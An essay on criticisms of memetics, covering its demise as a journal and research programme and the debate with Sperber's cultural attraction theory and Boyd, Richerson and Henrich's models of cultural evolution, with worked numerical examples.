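# Critiques of memetics and the debate over whether it makes predictions

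## What memetics claimed, and why its journal closed

Memetics is the theory that culture evolves by natural selection among memes. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a belief or a technique, that people supposedly copy from one another much as parents pass genes to their offspring. Most people now use the word for internet jokes, which are only one kind of meme. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the term in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*, and for about thirty years afterwards a loose group of philosophers, psychologists and enthusiasts tried to build a science on the idea. They had their own journal from 1997 to 2005. Few researchers today call their work memetics, although the wider study of cultural evolution has grown.

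One recurring criticism of memetics, among many, is that it supplies a new vocabulary for culture but no new predictions about it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote in 1999 that memes "make no predictions and cannot be falsified", as the anthropologist Robert Aunger reports in his *Introduction* to the collection *Darwinizing Culture* (2000). The Neuroanthropology blog post *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) quotes another writer who found it "hard to see exactly what empirical predictions follow from the theory".

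Whether they are right depends on what counts as a prediction. A theory has predictive content if it implies claims that its rivals do not and that observation could show to be false. "Ideas spread from person to person and change on the way" could in principle be false, but every theory of culture implies it, so its truth does not support memetics in particular. "Successful memes are good at spreading" sounds more specific to memetics, but no observation could contradict it if success is measured only by spreading. The memeticists needed claims that met both conditions, and whether they found any is still disputed.

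### Culture as a second replicator

Dawkins came to culture while trying to show that natural selection would work on any material with the right properties. He called anything with those properties a replicator, meaning something that gives rise to copies of itself and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. A gene qualifies because cells copy it and its effects on the body help determine how many bodies in the next generation carry it.

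Replicators evolve when copies resemble their originals (heredity), when copying sometimes introduces differences (variation), and when some variants leave more copies than others because of those differences (selection). For example, singers sometimes misremember a line of a folk song, and listeners learn the versions they like and sing them to others. Over time, the surviving version tends to be easy to remember and pleasant to sing, though nobody planned this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), described this process as an algorithm, a mindless procedure that works whatever the material. Blackmore (2010), in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, quotes his summary, "a scheme for creating Design out of Chaos without the aid of Mind."

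Dawkins gave three marks of a good replicator: copying fidelity (how closely a copy matches its source), fecundity (how many copies the replicator produces) and longevity (how long each copy lasts). Longevity matters least, since it helps mainly by allowing more time for copying. Fidelity is the problematic one, because copying must be loose enough to produce variation for selection to work on, yet accurate enough that improvements don't vanish within a few rounds. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who became the best-known advocate of memetics with *The Meme Machine* (1999), answers that human culture clearly does accumulate improvements, so human imitation must be faithful enough.

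Memetics differed from rival theories in taking the meme's-eye view, which explains a piece of culture by what helps it spread, whether or not it benefits the people who carry it. The simplest example is a chain letter, which consists of an instruction to copy it, backed by threats and promises, and circulates without doing its senders any good. Dawkins saw the same structure in the major religions. He also thought this view made sense of priestly celibacy, because a priest without children has more time to pass on the faith. He complained that his fellow biologists always wanted to trace culture back to "biological advantage". Blackmore draws the same contrast with rival theories, most of which treat culture as ultimately an adaptation that serves human genes, while memeticists treat it as a second replicator that arose by accident from human imitation.

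Dennett advocated memetics but doubted that it would become a science. The same meme can exist in a brain, on paper or on a disk, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would read it from brain tissue as biologists read DNA. He added that memes mutate quickly and merge, that people alter them on purpose, and that clever people in similar situations independently invent similar things. He concluded that even if memes do descend from one another with modification, "our chances of cranking out a science that charts that descent are ...". Aunger points out that these are empirical claims and that hardly anyone had tested them.

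Blackmore argues that memes exist by definition. She defines a meme as "that which is imitated", and since people do imitate one another, whatever they pass on by doing so is a meme. On this definition, the existence of memes is no more doubtful than that of bicycles or the days of the week. She acknowledges that this proves little. One could define "plemes" as all city streets with plane trees in them, she writes, and plemes would certainly exist, but a science of plemes would probably be a waste of time. Her definition therefore doesn't settle whether memetics makes predictions.

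Blackmore also accepted a challenge from the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who had asked what anyone gains by calling the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme if the only sign of their power is that they are common. She and two colleagues, Larry Bull and Nick Rose, tried to measure that power without relying on how common the notes were. They gave children aged four to eight four keys, each of which played the opening notes of a different well-known symphony. They predicted that the children would press the Beethoven key most often even if they liked another tune better. This was a proper test because the children could easily have preferred to press another key. It produced no result because the team could not find children who were old enough for the task and did not already know the music.

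Her larger predictions concern human evolution. Once early humans could imitate well, she argues, practices began to spread by copying, some useful, like making fire, and some useless, like wearing feathers in the hair. People who copied badly lost out in both cases, so genes for better imitation spread, and with them bigger brains. She calls this process memetic drive, and it led her to predict that the parts of the brain that grew most in human evolution would be those involved in imitation. She counts a 1999 brain-scanning study by Marco Iacoboni and colleagues as confirmation. She would have been wrong if imitation had turned out to depend on regions that hardly grew. But anyone who thinks that learning from others helped early humans survive would expect much the same pattern, with or without selfish memes. Also, a scan of living people can show where in the brain imitation happens,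 but it cannot by itself show which regions grew.

Another prediction was that any system able to imitate sounds and follow another's gaze should develop its own language, even if the language brings it no benefit. Populations of imitators that never settled on shared words would have been evidence against this. Blackmore cites Luc Steels's work, in which simple robots and software agents did settle on shared words. This is a better result for her, because the absence of benefit is close to the theory's central claim, but it shows only that language can arise this way, not that human language did.

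Other theorists readily accept that dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk. With memetic drive, Blackmore goes much further than her rivals. She expects that the accidental course of past fashions set the direction of human genetic evolution, leaving brains suited to the particular sounds, rituals and tunes that happened to win. Evidence that our capacities for music and ritual followed their usefulness at every stage would count against her, but it is hard to see how anyone could collect it, since those fashions left few traces. In a lecture abstract, *Why is there still no science of memes?* (2005), Blackmore nonetheless wrote that researchers in robotics, neuroscience and animal behaviour had confirmed several key predictions.

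### Aunger's verdict

*Darwinizing Culture* came out of a conference at King's College, Cambridge, and included both supporters and critics of memetics. Blackmore defended the ambitious version of the theory. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, was sympathetic and told memeticists to get results and leave definitions until later. The psychologist Henry Plotkin and the modeller Rosaria Conte wanted a firmer basis in psychology. Kevin Laland and John Odling-Smee accepted memes but added that each generation also inherits an environment its predecessors have altered. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that culture can evolve without replicators, and Dan Sperber argued that true copying is rare in cultural transmission. The anthropologists Adam Kuper and Maurice Bloch thought memeticists were repeating old mistakes because they didn't know anthropology. Bloch argued that any count of the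 separate "bits" in, for example, a farmer's knowledge of the weather would be arbitrary. A Times Higher Education review, *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, called this objection "quite devastating".

Aunger, who edited the book, opened it by suggesting that memetics was a "non-progressive research program". The phrase comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme progressive if its successive revisions led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only accommodated known facts. Aunger's evidence was that twenty-five years had passed without any sustained effort to produce a general theory of cultural replicators. That is stagnation, a slightly different failing from the one Lakatos described, but by the end of the book Aunger was applying Lakatos's test itself.

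In his closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Aunger starts from the fact that people in the same group tend to believe and do similar things. They may have learned these things from one another. They may also share genes that produce the same response to the same surroundings, have each learned the same lesson alone, or be responding to tools and buildings that earlier generations left behind. Only the first explanation leaves room for memes, and even then a transmitted message is a meme only if some property of it influences how often people reproduce it. Aunger finds no proof that such messages exist, and he rejects Blackmore's argument because defining memes as replicators cannot establish that anything in culture fits the definition.

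He asked for evidence of one of two kinds. Indirect evidence would be cultural change that had its own direction, benefited memes, and could not be explained by people pursuing their goals. But culture is overwhelmingly useful to people. If memes are symbionts that prosper by being useful, we would expect tools to improve whether people select the tools or the memes evolve to be more useful. Aunger saw no easy way to separate the two explanations.

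A later candidate for such evidence is the European witch persecutions, which killed about forty to fifty thousand people. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, draws on work by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry, who investigated who gained from the mass trials in the German city of Trier. They found that the persecutors made no money, the trials were expensive, and whole communities suffered. They concluded that beliefs about witches had evolved in ways that helped the beliefs spread without benefiting anyone. This is the right sort of case, and probably the best one memeticists have. But Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, notes that theorists of gene-culture coevolution, the rival school of Boyd and Richerson, also allow for harmful cultural traits, so harm alone does not distinguish the theories.

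Direct evidence would be a mechanism that explains how information passes from one mind to another faithfully enough to count as copying. Hull thought this demand premature, because early twentieth-century geneticists did good work with only working definitions of the gene, and Darwin had managed with less. Aunger replied that the cases differ, because genes are now an established channel of inheritance and might already account for whatever memes are supposed to explain, so a proposed new channel needs stronger evidence. Another weakness in Hull's comparison is that memeticists had nothing like the ratios early geneticists could predict without knowing the molecule involved. Crossing two hybrid pea plants, for example, produces the dominant trait in about three in four of the offspring.

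Aunger had studied how a limited set of beliefs passed between people in a small oral society. Even with elaborate statistics, he could not estimate how much of this transmission came from the older generation and how much from contemporaries. Despite this difficulty, he thought memetics needed to produce either correct new predictions or proof that cultural replicators exist, and fairly soon.

### The journal and its three challenges

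The *Journal of Memetics* had appeared online since 1997. Its editors added the subtitle *Evolutionary Models of Information Transmission* because of "the current vagueness of the concept meme", according to the part of their founding statement reproduced on a wiki page, *Journal Of Memetics*. One of the editors, Bruce Edmonds, called himself a "memetic agnostic". Edmonds (2002) warned readers in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* that the field would become a footnote unless they met three demands.

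He first wanted one conclusive case study, however humble. It had to exhibit a physical copying mechanism outside the mind, with few errors, and lines of descent long enough for adaptation to occur. Success over a long period had to go with identifiable advantages of the meme, and the figures had to agree with population genetics, for instance with a theorem of George Price. Price's theorem gives the change in the average value of a trait over one round of copying:

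Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w the number of copies each item leaves, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the change in the trait during copying. If z were the regularity of a nursery rhyme's metre, the first term would measure the tendency of more regular rhymes to leave more copies, and the second how much reciters alter the metre as they pass the rhyme on. Selection explains the change only where the first term dominates, which is one reason to insist on faithful copying. Edmonds proposed studying nursery rhymes, since children learn them by rote and printed versions go back centuries. He also proposed legal phrases, which lawyers repeat exactly because new wording could allow a court to interpret them differently.

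Edmonds's second demand was for a theory of when a memetic explanation is better than an ordinary one. He might tell a friend that the 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester, but people value that information because it is true, and they check it against the timetable instead of trusting a long chain of hearsay. A nursery rhyme may be different. If almost any rhythmic words would send a child to sleep, the rhymes that survive may do so because they are easy to remember. Edmonds wanted a theory that observation could refute and that would sort such cases in advance, using information researchers could obtain. Of the three demands, this one is the closest to a demand for predictions, and he admitted that he did not know what the theory would look like.

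Lastly, Edmonds asked for a computer simulation in which a memetic process emerges among believable individuals without the programmer building in imitation. He compared the task to simulating the origin of life from chemicals. Blackmore's imitating robots do not meet this standard, since their designers built in the imitation.

The arguments over definitions continued. In March 2004, Duthie complained in the journal that debate about metaphors was holding the field back, and urged memeticists to study real examples. A year later, Blackmore told an audience in Washington that the field's only electronic journal "seems to have failed".

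The last issue, published in 2005, included a short obituary by Edmonds, *The revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy*. New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes its main passages. Edmonds distinguished broad memetics, which covers any evolutionary model of communication or social life, from narrow memetics, which depends on a close analogy between memes and genes. He wrote that the broad kind was doing well under other names and in other journals, but that the narrow kind had failed for two reasons. First, its adherents had mistaken redescription for explanation, but describing something in a certain framework does not show that it has the properties the framework assigns to it. Second, they had been over-ambitious, trying to explain religion or consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models of anything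 simpler.

Two of the publication counts in Chvaja's account are shaky. Chvaja writes that the journal published 41 original studies and four commemorative ones, and also, citing Edmonds, that 41 articles in the Web of Science database used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004. The repeated 41 could as easily be a slip as a coincidence. Tim Tyler, a defender of memetics who tried to reproduce Edmonds's figures, says they came from Google Scholar. Chvaja also writes that the journal existed until 2005 but was "discontinued in 2004" for lack of good submissions. The two dates could both be right if the editors decided to stop some time after the March 2004 issue and published a farewell issue the following year.

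Edmonds's obituary included a graph showing mentions of memetics peaking in 2001 and then falling steeply. Tyler repeated the search in November 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He argued that the apparent collapse arose because Google Scholar takes a year or two to index new papers. He seems to be right about the graph. *What happened to Memetics?*, a later plea for reviving the field, counts 6,538 academic articles mentioning memetics between 1979 and 2013, 4,957 of them from 2005 or later, and treats this as proof that the field is alive. But a search for a word also finds criticism, obituaries and passing references, so the totals show that people kept discussing memetics but give little indication of whether anyone was testing it.

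The journal closed because it received too few good submissions. That could happen even if the theory were true, since a free online journal with little prestige is a poor place for a young researcher to publish, and by Edmonds's own account sound work on cultural change was going elsewhere. The closure does not settle whether memes exist, but it is stronger evidence against the narrow programme as a guide to research, because the journal was the obvious place to publish the results that Aunger and Edmonds had asked for, and because researchers in the broad tradition studied the same untidy subject and still found things to test. Chvaja attributes the difference to the memeticists' early attachment to gene-like units. Blackmore returned to the problem after a meeting on memetics in August 2019. She wrote that if memetics and conventional cultural evolution theory were the same, she might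 as well give up on memetics, and if they were different, "are there testable predictions that would discriminate between them?"

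## The objection that ideas are rebuilt, not copied

If memes are replicators, people must copy them from one another fairly accurately. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this seldom happens. Since the 1980s he has been developing an "epidemiology of representations", the study of how ideas, practices and objects spread through a population and why some become common. He explains large patterns, such as a shared religion, by adding up many small events inside people's heads and between people, much as epidemiologists explain an outbreak. He doesn't regard ideas as diseases, and he points out in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (Sperber, 2005) that the approach applies just as well to good habits.

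Sperber begins with conversation. When a vervet monkey gives the leopard alarm, the others learn that there is a leopard without having to wonder what the caller had in mind. Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson argue that human words only give evidence of what a speaker means, though many people picture the speaker putting a thought into words and the hearer taking it out again. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the hearer to shut the window, and the hearer has to work that out from the situation and from what they both know. She ends up with a thought of her own and keeps the part that is useful to her. Sperber thinks imitation is similar. A person who watches a friend cook a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce the friend's mistakes.

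People reconstruct an idea when they form it from a partial cue, using inference and prior knowledge. If people mostly reconstruct ideas, the ideas will change nearly every time someone passes them on. Sperber contrasts this with genes, which might mutate once in a million replications (1996, quoted in Gil-White 2005, *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*). With so few errors, even a slight advantage can add up over many generations. An idea that changes at every step may lose whatever made it successful before selection can build on it. Gil-White rejects Sperber's conclusion, arguing that whether an error rate is too high depends on how strong selection is.

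Yet people do cook the same dishes and sing the same songs for generations, which suggests that they copy faithfully. Blackmore argues similarly that human imitation must be accurate enough because culture accumulates improvements. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argues that this reasoning assumes what needs explaining, since stability is evidence of faithful copying only if nothing else could produce it.

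### Three conditions for copying

Sperber sets three conditions for one thing to count as a replication of another. The original must cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original in the relevant respects, and the process that makes the copy must get the information that makes the two alike from the original. Aunger calls these conditions causal efficacy, similarity and inheritance. A defender of memetics quotes Sperber's conditions approvingly in the blog post *Daniel Dennett* (2013).

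Contagious laughter shows why the inheritance condition is needed. One person's laugh causes another's, and the two laughs are alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh and needed only a trigger. Blackmore agrees that this is not copying, unless someone deliberately mimics another person's laugh.

Sperber's other example is more contentious. He compares two series of drawings in which each person copies the previous person's attempt. One series starts with a more or less random scribble, the other with a slightly wonky five-pointed star. The scribbles get steadily less like the original, while the stars stay stars and even become neater. In one sense, people copied the stars less than the scribbles, even though the results suggest they copied the stars better. They recognised a star and drew the one they already knew, whereas faithful copying would have kept the wonkiness.

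Dawkins used a similar example to defend memes. He argued that what passes from person to person is in effect an instruction, such as "draw a five-pointed star", and that such instructions are "self-normalizing", meaning that anyone who grasps the instruction will correct the slips in the last drawing. He also pointed out that a stranger could probably sort the scribbles, but not the stars, into the order people drew them. Sperber replied that each person sees only a drawing, not an instruction, and has to infer what the previous person was trying to draw. They can do this because they already know what stars look like, so the information that corrects the slips comes from their own heads.

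In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board and a student who, without thinking, writes it correctly in her notes. If she were simply copying, she would reproduce the mistake and pass it on to anyone who borrowed her notes.

These critics accept that some transmission is close to copying. A child learning the word "dog" more or less imitates its sound, but she has to infer its meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. When she hears someone say "what a nice dog!" about a terrier, she has to work out that the word applies to all dogs but not to cats. So a word can be partly copied and partly rebuilt, and we need observation to find out how much of each.

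### How attraction produces stability

Sperber argues that ideas stay stable because people tend to change them in the same directions. A cultural attractor is a version of an idea or practice towards which people's reconstructions tend to drift, as the wonky stars drifted towards a regular one. Cultural attraction theory, the later form of his epidemiology, explains stable culture mainly by this drift.

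Suppose a story exists in two versions, A and B. Every person who hears it retells it once. Someone who hears A retells it as B 40% of the time, perhaps because B has a more natural ending, and someone who hears B retells it as A 10% of the time. If p is the share of A in one round, the share in the next is

0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

| Round of retelling | Share of A, starting from all A | Share of A, starting from all B |
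|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The population settles at 20% A from any starting point. At that level, 40% of the 20% who tell A switch to B and 10% of the 80% who tell B switch to A, so the two flows balance at 8% of the population each way. Each telling leads to exactly one retelling, whichever version it is, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero throughout, and all the change comes from the term for alterations during copying. Someone who only counted versions, starting from all A, might wrongly conclude that B was the fitter meme.

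Suppose two villages have never been in contact, and one starts with A and the other with B. After ten rounds, their shares of A differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a visitor who heard the story could hardly guess which version the village had started with. One telling picked from each village would match the other about 68% of the time. The villages are alike because their people change stories in the same way, even though neither village got its version from the other. Similarity alone is therefore not evidence of copying. Testing for copying requires comparing what individuals heard with what they then said.

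Claidière and colleagues built a similar model of how English speakers might come to pronounce the borrowed Latin word "data". In their model, each "dar-ta" leads to five more utterances of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only a tenth of a "dar-ta", because "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. Although both pronunciations produce more of themselves at the same rate, "day-ta" rises from one utterance in a thousand to 86% after forty steps. The numbers are invented and the authors offer the model as a sketch, so it shows only that attraction could produce a stable majority.

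Their evidence for real attractors comes from colour words. Children learning "red" hear people apply it to many different shades, but they settle on the shade that human colour vision makes most salient, rather than the first sample or the average. This is why basic colour terms have similar meanings in many languages. Words such as "crimson" and "indigo" have no such salient shade, and people disagree more about them.

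Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, describes another case, in which the philosopher Shaun Nichols predicted that rules of etiquette would last longer if breaking them was disgusting, since people remember disgusting things well. Nichols took rules from a Renaissance guide to manners by Erasmus and asked one group of people whether the forbidden behaviour was disgusting and another whether the rule was still in force. Most of the rules against disgusting behaviour had survived, and most of the others had not. This was a proper test, because Nichols measured disgust separately from survival. But it is better evidence that psychology affects which rules survive than that people reconstruct ideas, since a memeticist could say that the disgusting rules were simply easier to remember.

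Children's contamination games fit the story of the two villages more closely. American children avoid "cooties", British children the "lurgi", and children in Madagascar, India and Japan have similar traditions, which seem to have arisen independently. If so, faithful copying doesn't explain why they are alike. But psychologists disagree about which mental disposition is responsible. One proposes a faculty for detecting social groups, and another proposes a link between disgust and morality.

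Morin thinks shared psychology matters most when a tradition passes through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others. The Kwaio of the Solomon Islands kept up a belief in ancestral spirits for perhaps two thousand years in tiny, scattered settlements. Most islanders have since become Christians, although the doctrine of the Trinity is much harder to grasp than the idea of a watchful ancestor. Missionaries can teach hundreds of people at once and have books and institutions to correct mistakes, so their message doesn't have to be intuitive.

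Attraction theorists can make the same circular argument as memeticists. Saying that people converge on an idea because it is an attractor explains nothing if it counts as an attractor only because people converge on it. Claidière and colleagues recognise this and say that calling something an attractor describes a pattern, which researchers must explain by identifying its causes in people's minds or surroundings.

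### Atran's specialised minds

Sperber complains that memeticists treat the mind as a general imitation machine that takes in any content equally well, much as an earlier generation of anthropologists treated it as a blank slate. The anthropologist Scott Atran developed this complaint in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001). He argues that the mind contains many specialised faculties, or modules, each responding to a particular kind of input. Information changes constantly as people communicate, but these faculties limit the results.

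In *Religion's Evolutionary Landscape*, Atran and Norenzayan (2005) describe faculties for understanding physical objects, living things and other people's minds. Babies show surprise when one solid object appears to pass through another, and both children and adults see dots moving on a screen as characters with goals. Atran and Norenzayan suggest that humans evolved to detect agents on slight evidence, because mistaking the wind for a predator is less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. This could help explain why gods, ghosts and spirits appear in every society.

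Atran predicts that the ideas that best engage such faculties will be the easiest for children to learn, the most likely to survive and the most likely to recur in different cultures. Psychologists can test the faculties without first counting which ideas are popular. A memeticist could accept all this and describe minds as the environment in which memes compete, but the predictions would then come from psychology.

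To apply the argument to particular memes, Atran proposed separating "core" memes, which a single faculty handles, from "developing" memes, which involve several. Aunger (1998), in *The “core meme” meme*, replied that neither mutation rates nor the length of transmission chains distinguished the two, and that nobody knew enough about mental representation to sort memes into types. That is a good objection to the classification, but it doesn't affect the broader claim that some ideas suit human minds better than others.

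Atran also looked at how people interpret the Ten Commandments, which should be a good case for memetics because believers have preserved and repeated them for many centuries. According to Atran and Norenzayan, members of the same congregation gave interpretations that other members could not consistently recognise as interpretations of the Commandments, even though a congregation shares its scripture and usually its preacher. But their summary gives no number of participants, and short moral rules are unusually open to interpretation. Members of a sailing club might agree much more about how to tie a bowline. A memeticist could also reply that the result is about meanings, while the meme is the wording, which has lasted very well.

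### What the replies save

Several memeticists have tried to show that reconstruction and replication are compatible. Dennett told Aunger that hearing something and correcting it still takes less effort and is more efficient than discovering it by trial and error. Aunger adds that error correction is also an important part of genetic inheritance, so a process can rely on it and still count as replication.

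The comparison with genes is weaker than it looks. When a cell repairs a fresh mistake in a DNA copy, it generally uses the original strand as its guide, so the correct information still comes from the source. The student who fixed the lecturer's spelling took the spelling from her own memory and only the choice of word from the lecturer. The comparison therefore holds where a message consists of standard items that people already share, chosen and arranged in a particular way, such as the words of a poem or the notes of a tune. It doesn't hold for laughter, which involves no such message, or for the story above, where the listener's "correction" turns A into B.

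The blog post *Daniel Dennett* argues instead that DNA copying also has systematic distortions, some caused by faulty error correction. That is true, but these distortions are rare enough to leave most genes intact, whereas Sperber claims that ideas change almost every time they are passed on.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has offered a test for telling the cases apart, and Blackmore adopts it. In what he calls evocation, the receiver already has the message and the stimulus only triggers it. In extraction, the receiver uses prior knowledge to decode a message that is new to her, and Boudry counts this as replication even if the process is roundabout. Gossip counts as extraction because the listener knows the words but not the news. Most stories also count on a first hearing. But the test applies to one exchange at a time. A listener may learn something new from a story and still retell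 it as something else, so a chain of extractions need not preserve what the first teller said.

The best evidence that people sometimes copy more than they need comes from experiments with children described by Blackmore. A demonstrator opened a box containing a reward, using both useful and useless actions. When the box was opaque, children and chimpanzees both copied the actions fairly accurately. When it was transparent, and they could see that some actions did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped the useless ones but the children kept copying them. In another study, children aged three to five readily copied pointless actions, but none of 46 bonobos did. The children did not behave like Sperber's soufflé cook, and they had no prior knowledge from which to rebuild the useless actions, so the information must have come from the demonstrator. This suggests that some gestures, and perhaps rituals,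 are copied, at least from one person to the next. The experiments do not show whether such actions would survive a long series of children copying one another.

Blackmore, in a reply to Sperber that Aunger also reports, predicts that if culture contains a replicator, selection should favour better means of copying it, and people should need to reconstruct less over time. She believes this has happened with language, writing and computers. In *Gene and Meme* she adds that copying has become more accurate where people copy the instructions for making a thing instead of the thing itself. A factory presses every DVD of a film from the same original, so a scratch on one disc doesn't pass to the others.

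Her history of technology is accurate but incomplete. People also wanted accurate records for their own purposes, so they might have invented writing and computers whether or not memes were competing for better copies. These technologies also preserve the text but leave readers to interpret it, so members of a congregation with identical Bibles can still disagree about what the Commandments mean.

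Aunger takes this separation further by pointing out that photocopies, faxes, chain letters and downloaded web pages meet all of Sperber's conditions. The page on the glass causes the photocopy, resembles it and supplies the pattern of ink. What is on the page can also affect how often people copy it, which makes it a replicator in Dawkins's sense whether or not anyone reads the copy. Aunger concludes that replication may be common between artefacts and least likely between minds, where Dawkins had expected to find it. He keeps the word "meme" for what people learn from one another and leaves others to name the replicating objects.

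He also suggests that speech or print might act like an enzyme, setting off the production of a new meme in the brain of anyone who hears or reads it. He thinks this would satisfy the inheritance condition, because the message connects the new meme to the old one. But an enzyme speeds up a reaction without supplying the ingredients, so the comparison suits contagious laughter better than copying.

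Sperber's objection therefore does not defeat the chain letter example, provided that the meme is the letter itself. A researcher could trace the letter's descent from copy to copy, identify the changes and test which wordings people sent on most often. This would not show how many senders believed the threats, or whether any two understood the letter the same way.

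## Darwinian models of culture without replicators

Sperber's objection applies to any theory that depends on faithful copying. The Darwinian models of culture that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have published since 1976 do not depend on it. According to their dual inheritance theory, also called gene-culture coevolution, people inherit through both genes and social learning, and each affects the other.

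Dennett had called natural selection a "universal acid" because he thought it could not be confined to biology. In *Memes*, a chapter first published in Aunger's 2000 collection, Boyd and Richerson (2012) reply that memeticists are too fascinated with this one idea of Darwin's. They think another of his ideas, population thinking, is more useful for studying culture, and they call it "a better mousetrap". A population thinker treats a culture as a changing collection of variants, such as different ways of planting maize, and asks what makes some of them more common from one year to the next. Some farmers copy a successful neighbour, some experiment, and some move away or die. Adding up these events doesn't require assuming that the variants are separate units or that anyone copies them exactly.

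They still think social learning is essential. Aunger reports two of their arguments. The first is that human knowledge accumulates too quickly for genes to explain. The second is that groups living in the same environment have different customs, which would be odd if each person learned only from that environment.

### Transmission biases

Richerson and Boyd divide the causes of cultural change into random events, natural selection, and the choices and changes people make as they learn. People may alter what they have learned (guided variation) or tend to adopt some variants over others (transmission bias).

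A content-based bias depends on the variant itself. In *Defining and explaining culture*, Sperber and Claidière (2008) imagine a comedian telling two equally popular jokes on television. If 80% of the people who pick up one joke forget it within a month, but only 20% forget the other, the more memorable joke will probably become a standard.

A frequency-based bias depends on how common a variant is. The best-known example is conformity, which here means adopting the most common variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. If 60% of a village ties a certain knot, someone who copies a random villager has a 60% chance of learning it, while someone who watches three random villagers and follows the majority has about a 65% chance.

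A model-based bias depends on who has the variant, for example when people copy someone successful or prestigious. Chvaja describes an experiment by McElreath and colleagues in which participants who knew how well others had done copied the more successful ones. When the others had done equally well on average, participants copied the more common strategy. These results support the psychology that Boyd and Richerson assume, although a memeticist could accept them as facts about the minds in which memes compete.

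### Three models of inaccurate learning

Boyd and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich answered Sperber and Atran in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd 2002). They accepted for the sake of argument that ideas are rarely discrete, that people copy them badly, and that people rebuild them under the influence of attractors. They then used three mathematical models to test whether selective learning could still keep traditions stable or improve them under these conditions.

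One model concerns errors. As an illustration with smaller numbers than theirs, suppose a tradition has two variants, everyone starts with the first, and learners misread what they observe 10% of the time. If q is the share of people with the first variant, the chance that a learner sees any one person as having it is

p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If each learner copies one person, p is also the share in the next generation. If each learner watches three people and adopts whatever most of them seem to do, the next share is

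p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Generation | Share with first variant, copying one person | Share with first variant, following the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 55% | 94% |
| Eventually | 50% | 94% |

While everyone still has the first variant, a learner who watches three people adopts the wrong one only by misreading at least two of them, which happens 2.8% of the time. The population therefore preserves the tradition even though individuals copy it inaccurately. A second village that started with the other variant would keep it just as well, so the difference between the villages would last indefinitely.

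Three people are too few to provide this protection if learners misread more than one observation in six, and the population then moves to an even split. Henrich and Boyd assume an error rate of 20%, but learning from ten people cuts the population's error to about 2%. They also assume that learners make mistakes independently and in both directions. Watching more people helps much less if a shared assumption leads learners to misread all of them in the same way.

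Henrich and Boyd add that a better variant can still spread under these conditions if successful people attract more learners. But errors keep pulling the population back, so a tiny advantage that can matter in genetic evolution would have no lasting effect. They think cultural advantages are usually large enough to overcome this, since innovations can spread within decades.

Their model of skill has no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to copy the best arrow-maker in a group of N people. Most end up worse than the expert, by a typical amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how widely. Now and then someone does better than the expert through luck or a fortunate mistake. The average skill changes each round by

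Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. If the typical loss is five times the spread (α = 5β), a group of more than about 83 people improves and a smaller group gets worse. Varied mistakes therefore help, because they give the next round a better expert to copy. Henrich has used the same reasoning to explain why people in Tasmania lost technologies over the past 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in the number of people learning from one another.

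The result contradicts Sperber's and Atran's claim that such inaccurate learning rules out cumulative improvement. But it depends on everyone being able to identify and watch the best arrow-maker, which is plausible in a camp of a hundred people but not in a country of millions. It also applies only to things that can get better or worse. Henrich and Boyd doubt that some religious beliefs improve in this way, because people tend to distort them in similar directions.

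In the remaining model, Henrich and Boyd use Sperber's attractors to argue against his conclusion. They imagine that people's ideas about the moon range from 0, a conscious being with moods, to 1, a big rock. Mixtures are possible, such as a rock whose colour expresses its feelings, but they are hard to think about, so learners shift them towards whichever extreme is nearer. Learners also give slightly more attention to people whose ideas are closer to 1, perhaps because those people are more successful.

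In their simulation, each act of learning halves the distance to the nearer extreme, so after five rounds only about 3% of the original distance is left, and almost everyone has one of two distinct ideas. The rock idea has an advantage of only 5%. It eventually wins, but with those settings it would take roughly 70 rounds to go from 40% of the population to 95%. This slow spread follows the standard equation for competing replicators, even though no learner copies anyone's idea exactly.

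In a sense, this result rescues memes, because strong attractors can sort a continuous range of ideas into types that compete like genes. But it requires at least two attractors, and learners must stay on the same side of the dividing line as the person they learn from. In the story of the two villages, 40% of the people who heard version A told version B, so people crossed the line too often for selection to have much chance of determining the outcome.

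### How much stability comes from attraction

If people misremember the story as before, but each listens to three tellers and follows the majority, version A ends up at about 4% in both villages, compared with 20% when each person listens to one teller. Conformity protects a local tradition when mistakes are random, but when mistakes strongly favour one version, conformity helps that version take over everywhere.

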